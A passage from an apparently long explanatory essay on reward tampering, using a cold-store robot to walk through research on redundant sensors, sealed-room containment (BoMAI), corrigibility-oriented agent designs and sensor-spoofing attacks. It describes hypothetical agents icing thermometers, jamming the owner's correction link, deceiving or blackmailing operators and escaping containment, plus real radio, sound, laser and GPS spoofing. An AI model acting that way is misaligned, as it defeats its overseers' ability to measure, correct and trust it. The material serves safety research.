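- more than 2*q* states report on *s*′.

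If at most *q* of 2*q* + 1 reports are false, at least *q* + 1 are true and agree with each other, so a majority vote gives the right answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only one report per state, so it meets this condition only if nothing is corrupt.

The time needed is finite but can still be long. The proof uses an agent that moves at random. With ten states, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states, its bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that explores more purposefully should need far fewer. The guarantee that average regret falls to zero covers only an agent that maximizes the true reward. An agent that maximizes the observed reward could learn exactly which reports are false and still stand in the shower to collect the false reward.

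The same arithmetic works for redundant sensors if each thermometer counts as a reporter on the same air. The majority reading stays correct with one false reading among three thermometers, two among five, or three among seven. Suppose the store is at 9 °C and the robot has made three of seven thermometers read 3 °C. The other four still read 9 °C, so the majority is correct unless the robot makes a fourth read 3 °C.

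If there are only two thermometers and at most one can be false, both are right when they agree, but the computer can't tell which is right when they disagree. The owner could also drop the majority vote and give reward only when every thermometer reads 4 °C or less. The robot would then have to falsify all seven, since it gains only from readings that are falsely cold. But one thermometer stuck at 9 °C would stop all reward. Accurate thermometers also disagree a little, unlike accurate reports in the theorem, because air near the doors is warmer than air near the compressor.

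The limit *q* is an assumption about the agent as well as the equipment. If the robot takes five minutes to strap a small cooler to one bulb, it takes twenty to do four. That is no longer than it takes to fit the false-voltage device, and the benefit over a year is just as large. Extra thermometers slow tampering, but they cap the number of false readings only if something stops the robot from reaching the next thermometer.

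Sensors that fail together violate the condition. If each thermometer independently gives a false reading 1% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about once in 3,400 readings, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. But if all the cables run through one junction box that fails once in 200 readings and makes every thermometer read 3 °C, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many thermometers the owner buys. In the theorem's terms, *q* is then the total number of thermometers. Random faults would affect the junction box only occasionally, but a robot looking for the easiest way to falsify the vote would start there.

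A blind spot shared by all the sensors has the same effect, even if none of them is faulty. Seven accurate thermometers can all read 3 °C while the middle of a newly delivered pallet is still at 12 °C. The remedy is a different kind of evidence, such as a probe in the food or an inspection by the owner. Her inspection could also count as the one safe report that makes voting unnecessary, provided the robot can't influence what she finds.

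### Channels that nobody counted

All these results assume that the designer has a complete list of the agent's actions and observations, but an intelligent agent might add to the list. It could find a new way to act on the world and use it to stage whatever its original sensors must detect for it to earn reward, then otherwise do as it likes. Everitt and Hutter raise this worry and propose action-observation grounding to address it.

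An agent is grounded in this sense if it searches only among policies that map its original history of actions and inputs to one of its original actions. In the cold store, those actions might be running the compressor, opening a door and moving the arm. The planner never considers acting through a radio link that isn't on this list, because no policy in its search space includes that action.

Grounding rules out plans that rely on extra channels, but it permits tampering through the original ones. Moving the arm is a permitted action, and the robot can use it to carry ice. A sufficiently skilled robot could presumably also build a second machine with its arm, using only permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter claim only that grounding partly avoids the problem of falsified observations. They say that their idealised agents are grounded by definition, and that how to guarantee grounding in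 a working system is an open question.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) has been cited as a real case of a search process that left its intended channels. It describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. A computer generated candidate circuits from ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches, built each one in real hardware, measured its output and bred from the best. The target was a 25 kHz signal, produced without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Ten of the twenty runs succeeded.

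Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably because they had become radio receivers. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial, and the transistors amplified signals from nearby PCs, which stayed steady for the two milliseconds the test took. Layzell had counted the transistors and switches as the circuit's means of producing a signal, but not the computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The score was partly at fault because it rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. Layzell had added the reward for strong output because early runs never got started without it.

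Other circuits depended on equipment in the room. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in to measure them, because it gave them a path to earth. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains.

Blind variation and selection were enough to find the channel, without a plan or any concept of a radio. But the experimenters had deliberately dropped the rules that keep conventional circuits predictable, and Bird and Layzell accept that such rules would make the results easier to understand. The experiment reveals a weakness in testing by simulation, though it doesn't show that every learning system will find a way round its sensors. A simulation contains only the interactions that its programmer thought to include, so a simulated cold store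 would contain the robot's arm and the thermometer, but probably not the motor's effect on the cable.

Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* why such a list is hard to complete. An embedded agent, unlike the agent in traditional models, is part of its environment. The environment can modify the parts it is made of, and its model of the world has to fit inside that world. By the same reasoning, a designer can't write down everything about a building with a robot in it. For example, the robot's motors give off heat, so parking next to the thermometer changes the reading even though "warm the bulb" is not on its list of actions.

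An agent might also alter its own program. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the ideal agent AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it is defined as if nothing in the environment could overwrite its policy. Everitt and Hutter drop this assumption and let each new state of the world change the policy. For example, if a robot's learned policy sits on a disk in the cold store, spilled water could change what the robot does next without passing through any sensor.

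### Sharing a sensor with the reward program

When the agent shares a sensor with the reward program, it has less incentive to falsify the readings because it needs them too. In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues expect sharing to curtail this incentive only "somewhat", and an example shows how much the effect depends on the rest of the reward.

Suppose one camera reads a dial thermometer on the wall and also guides the robot around the store. The robot earns half a point for every minute the dial is at 4 °C or less, and up to half a point for moving pallets, which a scale at the loading dock counts. If it tapes a photograph of a cold dial over the lens, its average reward from the dial rises from 0.475 to 0.5, but it can no longer find the pallets and loses up to 0.5. If the reward program used a separate camera, the robot could cover that one, gain the same 0.025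 and still find the pallets.

If the robot instead earned nothing for pallets and the full point for the dial, it could leave the photograph over its only camera and receive 1 every minute without moving. It couldn't see, but it would no longer need to. A shared sensor deters tampering only while the agent still needs true information to earn some other part of its reward or to keep the deception going. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser takes the delusion box because it, too, can get its reward without true information.

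Sharing sensors also lets the agent choose the reward program's input. Everitt and Hutter mention a hypothetical vacuum cleaner that earns reward for seeing no dirt and points its sensors at the clean part of the room. It does this without modifying the camera or blocking the lens, and robots normally turn their sensors, so the designer can't treat every change of view as tampering. A separate camera fixed to the ceiling would prevent this, but the robot could then cover that camera's lens without blocking its own view, so which arrangement is safer depends on whether the robot can reach the ceiling.

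### Does hiding the mechanism help?

Hiding how the reward works may only delay the agent, because it can find out by experiment. Suppose the owner puts the thermometer in one of twenty identical boxes on the wall. On a day when the store is a little too warm and the reward is 0, the robot could cool ten of the boxes and see whether the reward changes. Each such test halves the number of candidates, so the robot could find the right box in five tests, which would take perhaps an hour.

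The search works because the reward carries information about where it comes from. Withholding the reward from the robot's inputs would stop it from running this search deliberately, but training would still use the reward. If the robot happened to lean something cold against the right box, the update would strengthen that behaviour whether or not the robot knew why. Layzell's circuits had no information about the measuring equipment either.

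Secrecy is more useful against an agent that plans, has few chances to experiment and would lose a lot if its owner caught it, because such an agent has to be right the first time. But secrecy becomes less reliable as agents get better at inference, and Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working indefinitely as capabilities grow. Secrecy also rules out one way to remove an agent's reason to tamper, which is to have it judge imagined futures with its present reward program, because the agent would have to be allowed to use that program.

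Whether other people can observe the reward program may also matter. In part of their analysis, Everitt and colleagues assume that the program is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a screen by the loading dock displays the current limit, and a fish supplier delivers only to stores that display 2 °C. The robot might then change the limit to influence the supplier, even if doing so didn't directly increase its reward.

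### The agent in a sealed room

If nobody can list every channel, a designer might try to close them all at once. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) propose Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent whose computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can only print text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no outside connection, and the room blocks every known way for information to leave while the door is shut. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step scores 0.

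BoMAI tries to maximise reward only within the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward, so gaining money or power outside would not increase it. The argument holds even if the agent knows the outside world exists, and Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to infer this without ever observing that world.

They acknowledge a gap in this argument. The reward is a number in a memory cell, and the agent might suppose that its reward is the number the cell finally holds rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations fit all the data, as the air and the cable did in the cold store.

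Since the agent can't tell from experience which explanation is right, Cohen and colleagues set its initial beliefs to penalise a model of the world for the memory it uses to predict rewards during an episode. If this takes *ℓ* cells, the model's initial probability is proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is a number between 0 and 1. With *β* = ½, a model that needs 20 more cells than another is initially about a million times less likely, other things being equal. If outside events determine the current rewards in a model, it has to keep track of the outside world during the episode. Otherwise, it can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens and then update it using memory that carries no penalty.

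They call a model "benign" if its rewards for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. Their theorem is that

the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward → 1 as *β* → 0

The proof combines three claims to show that the agent eventually favours only benign models. First, the agent's favoured model eventually predicts accurately. Second, any accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. Third, with a severe enough penalty on memory use, the agent eventually stops favouring any model that uses more memory than the true one.

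The second claim is an assumption. Cohen and colleagues support it with the intuition that a room plus a world takes more memory to simulate than a room alone. Their evidence is modest. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. They also assume that the true world is among the models the agent considers, which makes BoMAI, in their words, "wildly intractable". The theorem applies only in the long run. For the period before the agent settles on benign models, they argue only informally that it will learn early that an open door means no more reward.

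The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, so something outside the proof must protect the program and the stored value. The room must block unknown ways for information to leave as well as known ones. A circuit that can turn its own wiring into an aerial is a reason for caution, although a room built to stop radio waves would deal with that case.

The operator is a weaker point than the room's walls. A benign model can still predict that flattery or a plausible wrong answer will earn a reward of 1. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has a reason to be convincing rather than correct. They think people can safely correct this fault by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. They take more seriously the possibility of blackmail, in which the agent might threaten damage outside the room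 unless it receives full reward. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. This requires him to notice every such attempt and be willing to discard the session's work.

Cohen and colleagues allow an automatic source of reward in place of the operator for simple tasks, so a sensor could supply the reward. But combining a sensor with a sealed room is difficult, as the example of a cold store shows. If the sealed room is an office where the agent writes refrigeration plans, a thermometer in the store can't supply the reward, because nobody can carry out a plan until the episode is over. Someone has to score the plan in advance, which is the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to replace. If the sealed room is the cold store itself, with a robot shut in overnight, a thermometer can supply the reward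 before the doors open in the morning. The robot then has nothing to gain from the world outside, but it could use the ice in the store to manipulate the thermometer's reading.

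## Agent designs meant to remove the reason to tamper

Locks, encryption and sealed rooms don't remove an agent's reason to tamper. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the possibility of tampering later would give a capable reward maximiser reasons to protect itself and deceive people in the meantime. Everitt and colleagues doubt that locks and encryption will hold against more capable agents, so they change what the agent maximises.

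Their causal influence diagrams show where to make the change. A diagram of the cold store over several days has a separate state, action, reward program and reward for each day. Dotted arrows into an action show what the robot knows when it chooses. Monday's action can affect Tuesday's reward through the food, as the owner wants, or through Tuesday's reward program. The owner can't delete the arrow from the action to the program, because the robot can reach the computer. But she can have the robot maximise a quantity that doesn't depend on Tuesday's program.

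She then needs something else to score Tuesday with. She could use the program as it stands when the robot chooses, which no later action can alter, or a quantity the robot can't influence at all, such as what she really wants. *MONA* (2025) instead removes paths by optimising each action only for its own immediate reward. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), researchers have also combined the diagrams with structural causal models and game theory, and have used these newer versions to define what it means for an AI system to be deceptive or manipulative.

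### Five agents among rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare their designs in a small grid world by working out what an optimal agent of each kind would do. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around the grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each step the reward is

*r* = *w*₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + *w*₂ × (rocks in the goal area)

Each weight is either +1 or −1, and each has its own square in the grid. When the agent stands on one of these squares, the sign of the corresponding weight flips. The weights initially reward rocks and penalise diamonds, which is the wrong way round. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both weights. She expects the agent to walk over her square and stay off the weight squares.

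In the table, *k* is the step at which the agent makes its choice and *t* is any later step. *R*ₜ is the reward function in force at step *t*, *Ṙ* is the one the user intends, and *R̃*ₜ is the one that would have been in force if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy.

| Agent | What it adds up over later steps | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | *R*ₜ(*s*ₜ) | Sets both weights to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
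| Current function, protective | *R*ₖ(*s*ₜ) | Avoids the user and the weight squares, and collects rocks |
| Current function, indifferent | *R*ₖ(*s*ₜ), planned as if the function will never change | Walks past the user and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | *Ṙ*(*s*ₜ), averaged over what the user might want | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | *R̃*ₜ(*s*ₜ) | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them |

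The grid holds one diamond and two rocks, so the standard agent can earn up to 3 reward per step after tampering, while an agent that does what the user wants earns 1. Comparing the agents by reward alone would therefore favor the one that tampers.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with the idea behind the two "current function" agents. He was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function, and he proposed that they score imagined futures with their current function. Suppose the robot considers changing the 4 in the reward program to a 40 and letting the store warm to 15 °C. A standard agent predicts that the edited program will return 1. A robot that applies its current program to the imagined store gets 0, so it gains nothing from the edit.

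However, the robot makes a new choice every day, perhaps with a new reward function. Suppose the owner plans to raise the limit to 14 °C next week for a delivery of bananas, which the cold would damage. After the change, the robot will let the store warm to 13 °C. Today's program scores every minute of that future as 0. The protective version of the robot takes this into account, so it has a reason to jam the wireless link before the new limit arrives. For the same reason, the protective agent in the grid world walks around the user and collects rocks.

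The protective robot doesn't resist every correction. If the owner wants to lower the limit from 4 °C to 2 °C for fish, the robot has no reason to jam the link, because a store at 2 °C also scores full marks under the current limit. A standard reward maximiser might jam the link to keep the easier limit.

The indifferent version plans as if today's program would guide all its later choices. It therefore predicts the same future whether or not the program changes, so it has no reason to cause or block a change. When the 14 °C limit arrives, the robot starts using it. The drawback is that the robot may prepare badly, for example by chilling the store hard the night before the bananas come. It also wouldn't protect the program from a fault or a burglar. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the versions depends on whether it matters more to guard the function against accidents or to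 let the user change it. They add that ordinary learning algorithms may already differ in this way. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent will really take, may be protective, while Q-learning, which assumes the best action at every later step, may be indifferent.

The indifferent agent's success in the grid world depends partly on the layout. It collects diamonds because the user's square lies on its way. If she stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to visit her and would keep collecting rocks. Indifference lets the user correct the agent, but she has to make sure the correction reaches it.

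Both versions also need the reward program to be private, unlike the limit displayed to the fish supplier, and to score states of the world rather than the program itself. The protective version further requires that the program carry no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise the agent might alter the program to learn something useful from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues accept that these conditions may hold only partly in many settings.

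An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), reached a matching result about agents that can rewrite themselves. If an agent foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current utility function, it won't change that function. If it doesn't know that it can rewrite itself, it may do so by accident. The paper also says that this safety is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad". In the cold store, a robot whose program has no lower temperature limit would protect that program even though it freezes the lettuce.

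This design requires an agent to evaluate its reward function on states it has only imagined. An agent with a model of the world can do this fairly easily, but many reinforcement learning systems have no such model and learn directly from the rewards they receive, so they are harder to convert. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, got around this in a version of rocks and diamonds where the agent can push a word that determines what earns reward. Their agent learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it could bring to the goal area, then pursued whichever the current rule rewarded. A standard agent soon learned to push the word and collected more reward, while the new agent left the word alone and did much better at collecting diamonds. The method suits a world whose reward depends on two simple counts, but it's less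 clear how to list the counts for a cold store.

### Learning what the user wants

A direct learning agent treats the user's instructions as evidence about an intended reward function that it never sees. It can't tamper with that function, because the function is a fact about the user, but it can affect the evidence. Everitt and colleagues show that its only reason to do so is to make the evidence more informative, provided that the user's messages are private to the agent, carry information only about her wishes, and don't themselves determine the reward.

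The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

*P*(goal | messages) ∝ *P*(goal) × *P*(messages | goal)

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the owner wants a limit of 4 °C or 14 °C. It receives a message that gives the limit as 14 °C. The designer has specified that such a message has a probability of 0.9 if the owner wants 14 °C and 0.1 if she wants 4 °C, so the robot becomes 90% sure that she wants 14 °C.

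Now suppose the robot sent itself the message. The message was then equally likely whatever the owner wanted, so the robot should stay at 50%. If the designer's specification ignores forged messages, the robot will be 90% sure of something it made up. Everitt and colleagues regard this as a serious difficulty, because the intended reward never appears in the agent's data, so the agent can't learn the correct probabilities from it. The designer has to supply the link between wishes and messages. One proposal derives the link by assuming the user acts more or less rationally towards her goal, but that assumption doesn't cover messages she didn't send.

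An incentive to seek information can also cause problems. The robot might question its owner forcefully until she answers, since her answers would tell it more about what she wants. And if its specification wrongly implies that a certain kind of message is uninformative, it will ignore a real correction sent in that form.

The counterfactual design doesn't require the designer to specify that link by hand. The designer picks a safe policy, and the agent predicts which reward function would have resulted if it had followed that policy. It then scores its actual behavior with the predicted function. In the grid world, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. In the cold store, it might be to run the compressor on a fixed schedule and touch nothing else. If the robot deceives the owner with a false temperature log, the deception affects her real decisions about the limit but not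 the decisions she would have made under the fixed schedule, so the robot can't gain by deceiving her in this way.

But to predict those decisions accurately, the robot must have learned how the owner sets the limit, and she must follow the same rules in both cases. The robot may also ignore a correction that she had good reason to make. Suppose it tries a new way of stacking pallets that blocks airflow, and the owner lowers the limit to compensate. She would not have needed to do this under the fixed schedule, so the robot may keep using the old limit.

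Unlike the indifferent agent, both learning designs can plan ahead for instructions that haven't arrived yet. If the robot expects a banana delivery, it can avoid chilling the store too much the night before. Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping this advantage while making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a process that simply returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

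### When the program is sound and the reading is false

None of this prevents the robot from putting ice on the thermometer. If the robot predicts tomorrow's reading and gives that prediction to today's program, the program returns 1 even when the bulb is iced and the store is warm. Tampering with the input is the more important case for rewards that come from sensors, and the designs for it are less complete.

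Everitt and colleagues change the grid world to show the problem. The agent now sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can stand on a certain square to stick a picture of a diamond on part of its camera lens, and the picture stays there as it moves. The agent gets the highest reward by covering its whole view with four false diamonds and then going to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

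One remedy is to let the reward depend on the full history of actions and observations, not just the latest observation. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid world, the agent gets reward for one step up and one step to the right, after which it must stop. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who knew the right actions could program them directly.

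A looser history-based rule would be more useful. The owner might reject any reading of 4 °C or less that follows an arm movement towards the thermometer. This rule deals with the ice if she has thought of it, but the robot might still lower the reading by stacking cold pallets under the bulb. A history-based reward also can't deter the robot from replacing the reward program, because the old program no longer gives rewards or penalties once it is replaced. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine it with one of the designs that protect the reward function.

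### Hibbard's rewards based on the agent's beliefs

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes computing utility from what the agent believes about the world. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges their happiness from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. A film changes what he sees, but it doesn't change his beliefs about the dogs because he knows it is make-believe.

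The agent first finds the model *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations. The model contains hidden variables, such as the temperature of air that no thermometer touches. The agent then considers each course of events *z* that those variables might have taken and weighs its utility by its probability:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

Suppose the robot has packed ice around the bulb and left the compressor off all afternoon. The thermometer reads 3 °C. The history includes the robot's actions as well as its observations, so the ice counts as evidence that the reading is false, and the robot's model gives a 98% chance that the air is above 4 °C. If cold air is worth 1 and warm air 0, the utility is 0.02 despite the good reading.

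Hibbard works through an example with a hidden variable that is either true or false and takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent guesses the variable one step ahead and earns 1 when the guess is correct. It normally sees the variable, but it can replace what it sees with a value it chooses. If the agent leaves its observations alone, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining step, for an average of 0.875. If it permanently replaces what it sees, it has to guess blindly and its average falls to 0.5. If its utility depended on the value it sees instead of the hidden variable, it could make that value match its guess every time and earn 1.

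The agent can learn that the variable is separate from the display by overriding the display for a step or two and then stopping. If the old value returns, something other than the display must have stored it. Similarly, if the robot takes the ice off the bulb and the reading climbs back to 15 °C, its model must include a temperature that stayed high while the reading was low.

But the agent's utility function must refer to the correct variable. The designer writes the utility function before the agent learns its model, so the designer can only provide a description, perhaps in words or images, for the agent to match with something in the model. Hibbard's description is "the environment variable that is observed", which he takes to mean the hidden variable. In a cold store, a similar description could fit the air, the bulb or the voltage in the cable. Cohen and colleagues' question about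 what the reward depends on therefore becomes a question about what the description refers to. This change may still be progress, because a designer who can inspect the model can check the match before the robot starts work.

Hibbard also proves that his agent won't change its own utility function, assuming that it rewrites itself only for a strict gain and that the environment can't read or write its program. The second assumption may not hold for an embedded agent, as the spilled water in the cold store showed. He gives two examples of such agents avoiding self-delusion but no general proof, and he says there can be no guarantee about an agent in the physical world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he answers the objection that the agent's model must be accurate by saying that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures. An agent that mistakes a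 pistol for a hairdryer may shoot itself while drying its hair. Such an error soon becomes obvious, but an error about the temperature inside a pallet might not.

Everitt and colleagues find that belief-based rewards remove the incentive for input tampering only under further conditions, including that the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. For example, one model might store "90% sure the food is cold" as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written to reward cold food under the old model would then reward warm food. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its old model or change the reward function to suit the new one. The indifferent version of the agent has no incentive to do either, but someone still has to update the reward function when the model changes.

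Even with a fixed model, the agent might find internal states that the reward function misreads. This resembles Byrnes's example of films that fool a frozen network, except that the misreading now happens inside the agent. Everitt and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that an agent with no reason to tamper with its model keeps a stable relation between the world and its beliefs, so people can in principle learn to read those beliefs. Experiments on neural networks are needed to show whether people can do so in practice.

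The observations must also reveal the truth at least some of the time. A model trained to predict readings may represent only what helps it predict them. If no instrument ever measures the middle of a pallet, the model may contain nothing about it, and a reward function can't use a belief the model doesn't have. An occasional probe at the loading dock would help, because the robot would then need to represent the food's temperature to predict the probe reading. Giving the reward only when the robot is at least 95% sure that the food is cold can also help, because the robot then has a reason to check.

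*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) instead removes the incentive during training. It studies a small finite world in which an agent cares for a recipient, including one case with a false report and another with a hidden observation. The training measure depends on the recipient's actual condition, and a theorem gives the share of the training signal that can be based on reports for the method to tolerate it. The paper leaves open whether a large model forms the internal description of need and consequence that the method requires. In a cold store, a problem arises before that question does. The designer of a finite model can define the measure on the true state, but the store's owner needs an instrument to find out the food's condition.

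### Treating reward as evidence

Belief-based rewards require someone to write a reward function in terms of the agent's internal states, which is hard if those states are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ordinary reward signal, but their agent uses it to learn which utility function is correct, then tries to reach states with high utility under that function.

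That change achieves nothing on its own. Suppose the agent reaches state *s* and receives reward *r*. If it treats *r* as the true utility of *s*, it rules out every utility function that gives *s* a different value. The expected utility of *s* then equals the reward, so the agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values it at +1. Both value the neutral position at 0. The program can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to 1. It would treat that reward as proof that losing is good, so it gives the plan a value of 1. The plan produces evidence for a goal that is easier to reach, but achieves nothing the program initially thought was probably valuable.

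To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter use two sets of beliefs. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the agent will receive reward *r* in state *s*, including the effects of any tampering. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that *s* is really worth *r*, given what the agent now believes about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if, for every reward *r* and every state *s* that could follow,

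*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

If the chess program tampers with its sensor, it is certain to receive a reward of 1, but it believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1. These probabilities differ, so the rule forbids the tampering. If the program loses without tampering, the expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position's 0.

Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of any permitted action *a* reduces to

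*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*)

where the sum runs over states *s* and utility functions *u*. The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by changing it. It can still learn from reward, because the rule restricts only what the agent expects to conclude. They compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk, but seeing milk should. Holding up a picture of milk as you open the door would break the rule.

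One advantage is that the designer only has to query two probabilities. She doesn't need a list of tampering actions or a way to recognise a falsified sensor in the agent's internal state. In the cold store, a robot that thinks warm food has a 5% chance of being worth 1, and knows that ice would guarantee a reward of 1, would have to leave the ice alone.

The rule doesn't exclude all false readings. In the neutral chess position, both sets of beliefs predict a reward of 0, so the rule allows a sensor stuck at 0. Everitt and Hutter reply that the agent has no reason to break its sensor in this way and that tampering usually takes deliberate effort.

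They also ran a small experiment with 20 states, which combined five situations with four conditions of the reward sensor: accurate, inverted, stuck at the lowest reward or stuck at the highest. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the rule left the new agent with only states in which the sensor was accurate. To set up *C*, the agent needed only two well-chosen states in which the designers knew that the sensor was accurate. It then solved linear equations to find the probability of each of ten utility functions.

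Ten candidate functions are very few, and the theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the two sets of beliefs to agree exactly wherever the sensor is accurate. Any real system would need to use approximations, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the result would hold under them.

The list of candidates might also include a function that values reward itself, which is a deeper problem. In the cold store, this function would value a minute at whatever number the computer finally receives. It fits every reward the robot could observe, true or false, much like the explanation of reward that Cohen and colleagues say nothing can refute. The more weight the robot gives it, the closer the two probabilities come in a state with a false voltage, until the rule permits the tampering. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions will start with too little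 weight to matter. A designer could instead admit only functions that ignore the condition of the sensor, but she would then have to know which part of the agent's internal state describes the sensor.

### A working version from 2026

The formal papers describe what an ideal agent would do, but few people have tried to build one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea of judging by present values to ordinary learning algorithms, using it to filter which experiences the agent may learn from.

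When a new experience brings a reward that differs from the agent's prediction, the program makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both using the original agent's current estimates of reward and future value, which it holds fixed during the comparison. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the episode.

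In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10 points, although it is really worth −1. An ordinary agent finds the switch and collects rocks. With the filter, the copy that learns from a 10-point rock starts to pursue rocks, which the original agent's estimates still value at −1. That copy scores badly, so the agent never learns from the false reward.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the filter in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Two of the robots earned false bonuses from simulated sensor faults. One of these had four legs and a motion sensor that overloaded when the robot hit the ground hard at speed. The ordinary agents exploited the false rewards in every task. The filtered agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, which the filter had no access to. On the simulated robots, they also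 did much better than agents that had stopped learning after their initial training, so the filter's success didn't come only from preventing change.

The agent has to start with some experience free of reward hacking, or it can't tell real progress from false reward. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this experience in copies of the environment where hacking was impossible. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the fault. The owner of the cold store could gather such data by keeping the robot's arm locked for a week.

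They also prove that if the agent's estimates are never wrong by more than *ε*, the filter rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2*ε*. If the estimates can be wrong by 10 units, for example, the filter is guaranteed to reject only experiences that would lower the return by more than 20. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so many smaller losses could add up.

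False readings remain the hardest case. In one grid world, the agent waters tomatoes and can put a bucket on its head that makes every tomato look watered. The filter worked there, but Opryshko and colleagues gave the filter a model of the world that the bucket didn't affect. A robot in a cold store would have to learn such a model. If its description of the store consists mainly of the thermometer reading, an iced bulb gives 3 °C and a reward of 1, as the robot's estimates predict. To save computing time, the program skips the comparison when a reward matches the prediction, so the robot would learn from the false reward without a check.

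## How sensors and secure hardware have held up under attack

Designs that remove an agent's reason to tamper still need accurate readings some of the time, and most also need the reward program to run as written. Security engineers have worked on both problems for decades, mainly with human attackers in mind. They can do a lot to protect a cable, a program or a stored value, but less to protect a sensor and very little to protect the scene it observes.

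### Signals that make a sensor read falsely

A circuit between a sensor and the computer converts the sensor's voltage into a number. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) surveys attacks that use radio waves, sound or infrared light to disturb the sensor or this circuit without direct contact with the device.

*Trick or Heat?* (2019) describes how researchers used radio interference to mislead the temperature sensor in an incubator for newborn babies. The incubator's controller responded to the false readings as if the temperature had really changed. With a 4-watt transmitter, the researchers made the incubator heat up to 38.5 °C from 1.9 metres away and cool down to 29 °C from 1 metre away, without setting off the temperature alarm. This attack would also suit a cold store, where a warehouse robot can drive right up to the thermometer and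 its motors already give off some radio noise. The paper proposes a cheap detector that looks for interference at the frequencies that affect the sensor.

Sound can mislead motion sensors. In 2017, Timothy Trippel and colleagues at the University of Michigan used a $5 loudspeaker to make a Fitbit count thousands of steps that nobody had taken, the same effect as Byrnes's paint shaker. Two years later, another team sent commands to voice-controlled speakers by shining a laser at their microphones from up to 110 metres away.

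Satellite positioning signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, and most civilian ones carry no signature, so a receiver may accept a stronger imitation. In 2013, with the owner's consent, Todd Humphreys's group at the University of Texas at Austin used a briefcase-sized transmitter to steer a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean. The ship's instruments raised no alarm.

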